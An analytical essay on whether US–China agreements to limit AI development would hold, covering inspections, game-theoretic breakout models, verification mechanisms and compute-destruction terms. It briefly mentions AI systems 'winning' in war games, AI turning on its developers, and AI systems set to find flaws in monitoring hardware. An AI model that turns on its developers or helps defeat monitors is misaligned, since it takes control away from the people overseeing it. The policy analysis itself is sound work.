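Many treaties have lasted for decades with few violations, and some scholars took this as evidence that international agreements work well without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, suggested instead that states may comply because they mostly sign agreements that require them to do what they would have done anyway.

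The "depth" of an agreement is how far it moves states away from what they would have done without it. If a government plans to build 90 missiles, it will have no trouble keeping to a limit of 100. A limit of 20 is much deeper, and the government gives up more every year that it complies. The deeper the agreement, the stronger the punishment has to be to keep everyone in it. The record of shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence of how long a deep one would last.

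Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of 20 past agreements were shallow and broke down at a rate of 1% a year, while four were deep and broke down at 8% a year. The average rate is 2.4% a year. A government that applied this average to a deep AI agreement would expect a 21% chance of collapse within ten years, when the true chance would be 55%.

Every serious proposal for limiting AI would be deep, meaning that it would require countries to change what they do. Even Plan A, the most permissive, would require companies to publish their algorithms and let a rival's auditors into their data centres. By contrast, the understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, about keeping humans in military decisions that involve AI, might last for decades, because it may require only what both armies were already doing.

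A treaty's long lifespan can also mislead because one side may keep obeying it long after the others have stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government does this because it is reluctant to admit that a treaty has failed. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this argument fairly well, since American officials suspected a breach years before Yeltsin confirmed it. A second paper from the institute (2026) predicts that China would sign limits on AI and ignore them, because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

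The motive is plausible, but a country that is behind also gains from an agreement that holds its rival back, and would lose that gain if the rival caught it cheating. The American withdrawals suggest a different danger, which is that a democracy can elect a leader who openly leaves the agreement. A closed state may find it easier to cheat in secret, but Chinese negotiators have at least as much reason to worry about whether the United States will still be in the agreement in five years as American negotiators have to worry about secret cheating.

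The record may also overstate the risk that deep agreements break down, because governments choose which treaties to sign. The United States and China would probably accept strict limits on AI only after something had frightened them badly, and that fear would make them less likely to leave. A strict agreement that both had signed should therefore be less likely to break down than the same agreement imposed on them today, though it is unclear how long the fear would last.

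### When inspections are themselves a threat

Better inspections seem likely to help an agreement last, but states often refuse them, for reasons that Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could in principle save the expense of an arms race by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating.

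Inspectors looking for violations also see how well a base is guarded, where its weak points are and what else is inside. If they learn enough, the inspecting state may prefer to use the information in an attack. An agreement is therefore possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to catch cheating without making the inspected country unsafe. Suppose the United States would sign only if inspectors had a 70% chance of catching a violation each year. If China felt safe with inspections that had up to an 80% chance, the two could make a deal. If any chance above 50% required inspections that revealed where to strike China's most important military systems, they could not, even if both sincerely wanted limits.

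Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein believed that the Americans were using the inspections to help overthrow him. The obstruction convinced the United States that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

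Between the world wars, Britain feared that broad inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on armies without such inspections. The great powers still limited battleships, because spies could count ships that large without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The INF Treaty was an exception. It became possible only when both sides decided that the inspections would reveal little of importance.

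On this theory, chips would be fairly easy to limit. Coe and Vaynman expect less conflict between openness and security when the restricted activity is slow, hard to disguise and takes place in a few large buildings. Their example is the production of nuclear material, and big data centres are similar in most of these ways. Research would be much harder to limit, because small groups can do it and it looks like ordinary software work. Inspectors would also learn less about a country's armed forces in a civilian company's data centre than in a military one, and a secretive government has more to hide in either than an open one does.

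Plan A would reduce the problem, because a foreign auditor cannot steal algorithms that companies have already published. The auditor could still learn how to sabotage the building, but under mutual compute destruction that ability is part of the plan. Engineers might also build chips with checks that confirm compliance without exposing much else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement based on verification would be more stable, because a cheater would struggle to build a large lead.

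The theory mainly explains why states do not sign agreements, but it also helps explain why agreements break down. Negotiators who cannot agree on inspections may produce an agreement that is vulnerable from the start. They may settle for weak inspections to get a signature, as they did with biological weapons, or for strong ones that the host country comes to see as spying.

### Evidence from war games

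The closest thing to a record for AI itself comes from role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, and compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

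Players agreed to slow down or to build the most powerful AI together in only a few games. When they did, the organiser could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or cheat, and would say how hard cheating was, based on how much work the players had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. Agreements that players drafted hastily near the end were especially fragile, and often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the last few minutes.

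The game also has American elections every four years, and the organisers decide the results partly by rolling dice. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, this usually did serious damage to trust and existing agreements. In some games, governments took strong action on safety early and then lost interest, which is a reason to doubt that a frightened government would stay frightened. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and signed a treaty with rigorous verification.

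This is suggestive, but there are several reasons not to estimate a probability from it. The findings come from the memories of the three main organisers, who do not report how many agreements the players signed or how many failed. The players were not heads of government and had nothing real to lose. They also knew that the game was about to end, so a team could cheat on the last turn without facing the consequences, whereas real leaders expect to keep dealing with each other. Asking players directly whether they want to cheat may also give them the idea.

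The AI Futures Project has run its own games. One contributor to Plan A says that his team has simulated this sort of agreement several times and that it often broke down. However, a participant in one game with a cautious and competent American government reported that the pause held and people kept control of AI fairly easily. In a later game, China was cautious but the United States was not interested. China had little to offer the Americans, and the AI systems won. The outcomes seem to depend heavily on how the organisers describe the two governments at the start.

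Another of Plan A's authors thinks that people worry too little about breakdown compared with covert projects. He cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7% a year. He thinks there is around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force its end. He also roughly estimates that the outcome of a breakdown would be about 1.3 times better than that of a successful covert project. Dividing 50 by 1.3 to adjust for this gives 38, so on these estimates breakdown is still almost twice as large a risk as covert projects.

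Even people who want Plan A expect it to have only an even chance of lasting ten years in good shape. But this estimate is the judgment of a small group whose own games probably influenced it, so the games and the estimate are not independent evidence. It implies a 50% risk of serious decay or outright collapse over ten years, which is near the top of the range from the historical cases and about where a deep agreement ought to be. A yearly risk of 3 to 10%, or 26 to 63% over ten years, seems a reasonable starting point, though a government with good intelligence about the other side's intentions should rely on that intelligence more than on any average.

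### How strict terms change the odds

Countries give up more by keeping to stricter terms. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Navies gave up battleships that had no other purpose, but a country that stopped developing AI would also give up medicines, profits and economic growth. *Plan A by AI 2040* therefore expects Plan S to be less politically stable than Plan A. In the Plan A scenario, AI-driven growth pays every American a dividend of $45,000 in 2032, and a president who left the agreement would put that dividend at risk. Under the ban in Plan S, there would be no dividend to lose, and a candidate could win votes by promising the growth that the ban prevented.

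The strictest proposals are also intrusive. For example, the MIRI draft's limits on research depend on monitoring individual researchers. According to the review, a taboo on AI research probably couldn't slow progress tenfold without massive surveillance, and would probably cause constant disputes over which research is legitimate. Each dispute would give someone a reason to call the agreement unfair. Finke adds that a signatory is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs.

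A very low limit can also make each violation more serious. Coe and Vaynman note that a country with a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less watching than one with a limit of zero, because ten hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a secret AI slightly better than everyone else's might be a minor problem under Plan A, where every country has access to very capable systems. But if development had stopped years earlier, a hidden project might be years ahead of anything its rivals could use in response.

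On the other hand, strict limits can be clearer. If large training runs are illegal, inspectors who find one do not have to decide whether it was safe enough or used an approved method. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the capability ceiling, which methods to ban and how many robots each country may have, and the agreement could fail at each round of bargaining. According to the review, the robot limits would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would favour the United States, and the Americans would object to one based on the number each country already had. Democrats and Republicans might also disagree, with Democrats wanting low caps to protect jobs and Republicans wanting high ones to create wealth. The MIRI draft would require fewer rounds of bargaining, though its council would still have to lower the limits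 as methods improved.

Strict terms can also reduce what a government would gain by cheating or withdrawing. A government that withdrew from the agreement in the MIRI draft would have little to race with at first, so its rivals would have time to respond. Under Plan A, it would already have the chips, methods and engineers, so the temptation to leave would depend much more on whether mutual compute destruction would work.

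It is hard to say which of these effects is larger, and the answer may differ between a secret breach and an open withdrawal. The risk also grows with the length of the agreement. If the risk of breakdown is 7% a year, an agreement that needs ten years to achieve its purpose has a 50% chance of breaking down first. An agreement that needs 30 years would face the same odds only if the yearly risk were 2.3%. The START series of treaties lasted about three decades, but each side gave up far less under its limits than it would under a halt to AI.

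## Whether a secret breach could be answered in time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that an AI agreement between close rivals would last even a few years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "breakout" is too easy. He thinks governments will take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only once they understand how powerful it is. By then, each government will believe that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, so each will want to race ahead and will expect the other to do the same.

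This is right only if a small lead is enough to win. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, he argues, a lead of a year or two would be just as decisive. In a fast intelligence explosion, a few months might be enough.

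James Fearon's doubts about overcoming nuclear deterrence apply here too, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists a similar objection. Even if tiny drones blocked most of an enemy's missile launchers, dozens of warheads would probably survive, and the enemy would likely fire them. A cheater would then need a much longer lead before it could safely dictate terms.

A secret breach is a disaster only if the cheater gains a decisive lead before anyone responds. If the other country discovers the breach in its third month and can restart its own programme at once, the agreement ends, but the two countries return to a race that neither has won. Whether a government should fear cheating therefore depends on how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive lead and how likely inspectors are to find the breach while there is still time to respond.

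### The price of deterring a cheater

Gan puts these two things into one model. Two countries have agreed to pause, and each can either comply or secretly advance. The outcomes have these values for a country:

- Both countries pause: 2.5.
- It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time: 3.2.
- Both countries race: 1.0.
- It waits while its rival advances: 0.6.

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and full control over the future at 4, and expects half of that control if both countries pause or both develop AI. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

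Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by breaking out and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Now suppose that inspectors look for secret programmes, and that evidence of one turns up at random at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months long, the chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one who isn't gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

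2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383. Deterring cheating therefore requires monitoring of at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also costs money. In Gan's example each country pays 27m, in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5, which limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can work only if the monitoring it needs is no more than the monitoring both countries will pay for:

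0.383/w ≤ 0.056

This requires a window of at least 6.9 months. For other values, let C, T and R be the payoffs from cooperation, breakout and a race, and let η be the cost of one unit of monitoring. The condition becomes

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/η

and both countries have to meet it.

Monitoring can be weak and still deter cheating. With a 12-month window, a cheater would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it failed, so inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time to make cheating a loss on average. Breakout could therefore be easy, as Aschenbrenner fears, and still not be worth attempting.

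But a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut this to 10%, a government would need to raise mw to 2.3, which takes six times as much monitoring. That would cost 5.2 in Gan's units, more than three times the 1.5 that each country gains by cooperating instead of racing. Weak monitoring is enough only if the government has judged its rival's motives correctly.

### Why the window shrinks

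In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and each month it also closes a share δ of the remaining gap G by copying. If u is the initial ratio of copying to its own research, δG/a, it catches up in

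ln(1 + u)/δ months

If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress at the start, the follower needs about twice as long as the original lead. If copying supplies 58%, the follower needs one and a half times as long as the lead, and with no copying it needs only as long as the lead.

During the pause, neither country's AI gets more capable, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. A country that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast, and one that started after two years would do it four times as fast. Copying doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by a smaller factor.

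| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value of cooperation falls below 1.0, and both countries would then rather race than pay for the inspections. The capability gap between them is still the same, so a government that watched only its rival's models would see no sign of the change.

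Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a lot.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both countries do matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
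| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control, not half | Month 10.8 |

(The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8 it would end before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.)

Under matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan estimates that this could cut the risk during a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The window needed falls from 6.9 months to 5.4.

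Negotiators can partly control how fast compute grows. Plan A holds AI at the level of top human experts for about five years, far longer than 18.9 months. But by the plan's figures, compute doubles only about every 18 months in those years, a third as fast as in Gan's example. On Gan's other assumptions, the agreement might then hold for roughly four or five years. The MIRI draft, whose council could limit chip production, would make the window shrink even more slowly. Software progress would shorten the window just as extra chips do, so the benefit of slower compute growth depends on limiting software progress too.

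### What the model leaves out

The dates depend on the values placed on survival and control, which Gan says no evidence guides, and on how dangerous the countries think a race is. If a race carried an 80% risk, as it does in Gan's simulation of the takeoff, it would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that caught its rival cheating would then do better to keep waiting, which is worth 0.6, than to restart. Its threat to respond would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring would deter the cheater.

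With the simulation's risks in place of the assumed ones, the threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. If a race carries a risk of only 28%, the threat is believable from the first day, but there is less to gain from cooperating, so the agreement fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. The agreement is therefore fragile when a race is too dangerous for the threat to be believable, and also when the danger is too low to justify much effort to avoid a race.

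The model counts only the money spent on monitoring and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A government that thinks inspectors are choosing targets will accept less monitoring than it can afford. In the model, every finding is also true and public, but real evidence is often disputable, as it was after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes its paused systems. But even if the follower cheats throughout the 36 months in the main example, the leader is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader gets there in month 39.6. The follower takes longer because once it is ahead it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The breach would be a disaster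 only if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead, such as launch a crippling cyberattack.

Some of the missing pieces would make cooperation easier. For example, countries that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating once. Others would make it harder. The main example fixes the leader's own breakout window at 12 months, but if that window also shrinks as compute grows, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The exact months therefore mean little, but the window gets shorter in every version Gan tries that starts with one.

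### Which agreement gives a cheater the least

In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simpler test. They ask how much the first country to cheat would improve its chance of winning the race. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would provide the guarantees. It could prove what the chip had been doing or block prohibited work.

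In their model, staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each country. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first country to cheat would otherwise win with probability q, neither has a reason to cheat as long as

U × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U might be 1.5 and p at least 10%. They base the 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, a country would cheat only if doing so gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold drops to 56%, so the threshold depends heavily on how much a government wants to win.

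The same test applies to signing. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race and values victory at 1.5, it should sign only if the race carries a risk of more than about 17%. If the risk is lower, China would have to offer it something extra.

Aarne and Petrie compare two designs. In one, the chips only report what they are doing, and each government remains free to leave. In the other, the chips enforce the rules, and nobody can change the rules without the consent of most or all members. Enforcement prevents any country from leaving overnight, but a government that found a way round the controls could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. The rival would need time to free its own chips, and in Gan's example each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

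Aarne and Petrie therefore think reporting is probably more stable. Both countries could restart at almost the same time, so the cheater's chance of winning would stay fairly close to one half. The drawback is that an open collapse would release the overhang. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, but Aarne and Petrie do not find that very plausible at present.

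Their model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction. Most governments would prefer defeat to destruction, and a government that finds defeat more tolerable has less to fear from a race.

Both models also assume that the two countries would have similar opportunities to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the opportunities would be very unequal, because the rule of law would make the United States more or less obey a treaty, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. If they are right, the United States needs to watch China more closely than China needs to watch it. Gan's dates would change little, because the follower's breakout already determines them.

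### How far behind China is

Gan's six-month gap is close to most current estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. By December, China's best models scored about as well as American ones had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

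Some estimates are smaller. A study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. In September, Mozilla estimated that models anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were 4.4 months behind closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

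The gap may now be growing. American restrictions on rented chips and better protection against copying could widen it to about nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also arrives at about nine months, by adding roughly two months to the usual estimate because American companies often hold back their best models for months before release.

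Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). That figure is a difference in test scores, but for an agreement the lead in time matters more. Gaining a few per cent can take months if the best models all score about the same.

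Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The response window depends on the second figure, which is harder to estimate because chips and copying affect it, as well as the size of the gap.

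American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours. Under the square-root rule, Chinese companies' own research would run at about a quarter of the American speed, compared with 13% in Gan's main example. In the closest case Gan calculates, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation lasts only until month 8. If the United States has only five times as much compute, as the national shares of 75% and 15% imply, the follower in the closest case catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation lasts until month 2.5.

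Copying matters just as much, and specialists disagree about how much of it occurs. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Much of the disagreement is about distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation helps but thinks it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If so, China's own research is stronger than Gan assumes, and the United States would have less time to respond.

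Better security would lengthen the window. Halving the rate of copying in Gan's model raises the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic thinks its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but expects some distillers to find ways round them. Other kinds of copying would be harder to stop. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions gossip between researchers, job changes and rebuilding from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

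Gan also gives a formula for a follower that can copy nothing during the pause:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

T is the catch-up time in months, L is the follower's lag, d is the month when the follower starts to cheat, and κ is its research speed relative to the leader's. The growth rate of research speed, γ, is 0.058 a month. The table shows the formula's results for a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, so κ is 0.25.

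| Gap at the start of the pause | Months to catch up at the start | Months to catch up a year later | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.5 | 4.8 | Month 4.6 |
| 5 months | 12.0 | 7.0 | Month 12.4 |
| 7 months | 14.6 | 8.8 | Month 17.3 |
| 9 months | 16.7 | 10.3 | Month 20.8 |

An agreement would fail within five months if the lowest current estimate, three months, is right, and would last almost two years if the highest, nine months, is right. Copying during the pause would shorten these times.

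People in Washington often say that the United States could slow down if it were further ahead. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Gan's formula gives a rough answer for a mutual pause. With no copying, the leader needs a head start of 11.6 months over a rival with equal compute, 7.3 months over one with half as much, 4.9 months over one with a quarter, and 2.3 months over one with a sixteenth. A country with far more chips therefore needs a much smaller lead in capability.

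Plan A would give up much of both advantages by 2040 and leave the two countries much closer to equal. Between equals, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so the window for a response lasts until that lead becomes decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, Gan finds that no agreement can start at the normal price of monitoring. If it takes 12 months' worth, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. The slower growth of compute under Plan A would lengthen the last two periods, but an agreement still could not start in the first case. There is much more time if Fearon is right, but if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could win, an agreement between equals needs much cheaper monitoring or some other way to stop a cheater, such as destroying its compute.

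### What inspectors could detect

The most thorough survey of monitoring methods is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024). It examines whether one country could confirm where another's chips are, whether a known data centre is running a large training job, and whether a safety test was done on the right model.

Finding the chips is the most practical of these. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Once engineers have made chips harder to tamper with, the chips could also report their rough location by timing signals to servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on spotting secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips.

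It is harder to show that a data centre is not training a large model. The operator could keep a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work in a facility that both countries trust. The operator would then have to show that too little computing time was left over for a prohibited run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours a month. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of verification will be difficult, but they are more hopeful about slow cables like those in the MIRI draft, which inspectors could check without seeing any code.

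Two countries could run safety tests in a secure area on a chip that runs only software both have approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. Basic versions exist, but they may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Even a perfectly secure test would be limited by current testing methods, which are still immature.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal things that no instrument would, such as a research team's plans. Governments have used both in other agreements, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well.

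These methods would slow a cheater down as well as expose it. Gan's model assumes that a cheater can secretly use its whole research programme, which would be difficult in practice. A cheater that relied on hidden chips would not have many. The AI Futures Project expects a search to miss 1.5% of China's compute. If a covert Chinese project had only that much, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about 43 months instead of 15, assuming a seven-month gap and no copying. If the government used its declared data centres instead, it could move at full speed, but on-site inspectors would probably notice within weeks.

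The long window for a hidden project would not last indefinitely, because better methods would let the same chips do more each year. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the great majority of the verification mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development. One version of the guarantee processor could be ready sooner, since engineers could probably design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They suggest that physical access can often take the place of such tools until they are ready. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore need many foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings, the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman found rivals most reluctant to give.

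## Terms that make a breakdown less harmful

Negotiators can influence how much damage a breakdown would do. They can choose where data centres are located, how many chips exist, how much notice a government must give before leaving, and what happens when the parties disagree. These choices matter because inspectors may miss a secret breach and can't stop a government from leaving openly.

### Destroying what the agreement allowed

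Plan A lets both countries build up an enormous stock of chips, so it proposes that each side be able to destroy whatever the other has built since signing. Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this, and would use both, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

One such term would have American companies build their new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each country's troops could seize the other's data centres nearby. The owners could not defend buildings so far from home, so they would probably wreck their own chips before they left. If the American data centres were in Northern Virginia instead, China would have to fire missiles at them, which could easily start a world war.

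The sites have to be close to the rival for this to work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, warns that if the sites were farther away, the two armies might fight over them or the owner might keep them. Both sides might also decide that an attack isn't worth it and leave all the sites standing.

The other way is to design each chip to stop working unless it keeps receiving a coded message from the rival government. China would send the codes for American chips and the United States would send those for Chinese chips, so either could shut down the other's data centres without attacking them. This fails if someone learns to fake the codes or disable the check. Kokotajlo says some people distrust a technical switch for that reason, while others think the United States would never agree to put its data centres in Mongolia.

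If the agreement collapsed, each country would fall back on its reserve of chips, which matches its share of compute before the agreement and stays out of its rival's reach. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests adding safer equipment to these reserves over time, such as chips that can run only one well-tested model.

The arrangement would have serious drawbacks even if nobody ever used it. Each government would put a growing part of its economy at the mercy of its main rival. Host countries would need persuading, although Kokotajlo thinks many would volunteer in return for money, part-ownership or access to the research. Mongolia's power grid can supply only about two gigawatts, roughly enough for two of the largest AI data centres, so someone would have to build power stations there first.

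Destroying data centres would not be enough either. Davidson points out in his Forethought critique that surviving chip factories could quickly replace the lost chips, and robots could replace lost factories. Each side would therefore have to keep its factories and robots within the other's reach too. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

### Noticing a breach and acting in time

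Davidson doubts that governments would detect a breach early enough. On his figures, an intelligence explosion in 2033 might last only 15 days. If inspectors needed a week to confirm the breach, the explosion would be almost half over before anyone responded. The cheater would meanwhile be copying its results to a safe place, so it would have a head start in the race to rebuild even if it lost every data centre.

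Plan A's limit on outgoing data would slow the copying of model weights, but it would let out plenty of written descriptions of new methods. A government in control of the building might also remove the limit.

A cheater could also order millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring equipment. Davidson proposes that developers everywhere train their systems to refuse such work, but he admits that engineers need to look for the same flaws to fix them.

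Kokotajlo proposes publishing everything that happens in research data centres in real time. He told 80,000 Hours that monthly inspections would leave a month in which to cheat, and that a few officials could mistake dangerous work for safety research. Rival companies would have the expertise to interpret the published records and a strong reason to do so. This should work well against a company that stretches the rules too far, but less well against a government that falsifies the records, which is the case that worries Davidson.

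Even after detecting a breach, the other side might act too slowly. A government that planned ahead could secretly disable the switches in its chips, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to protect its data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding each country's military from going near its own sites.

A third power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States could not stop a European breach by itself. It would have to trust China to help, but China might be cheating with Europe.

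### Would a government carry out the threat?

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's compute would choose not to. Suppose the United States breaks the agreement. If China destroys the American data centres, it will probably lose its own in return, and its companies and citizens will suffer immediately. If China does nothing, it keeps its data centres and can join the race.

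Retaliating might even make China more likely to lose that race, because it would restore the old ten-to-one American advantage in compute. The United States would also have a head start from its breach.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading here. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops countries from striking first, which is what everyone wants. Under Plan A, the country that strikes first is the one trying to enforce the agreement, so if fear of retaliation stops it, the cheater gets away with the breach.

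*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, adds that a missile launch is easy to recognise. Radar can detect it, and each side knows that the other can detect it too. No equivalent signal shows that AI research has become dangerous, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

Governments might also destroy compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. According to the critique, China might do it if its economy depended less on chips than America's, or an unstable president might do it during a dispute over something else. The United States might also be tempted, since this would restore its old lead in compute.

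Kokotajlo thinks this high cost is useful. If destroying compute were cheap, governments would threaten to do it in tariff disputes. Because it is expensive, they would do it only to prevent something worse, and would use trade restrictions and ordinary diplomacy against smaller dangers. He also argues in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that nuclear weapons hardly ever endanger the country that owns them, whereas AI systems might well turn on their developers. A government that believed this would have less reason to violate the agreement and more reason to stop others from violating it.

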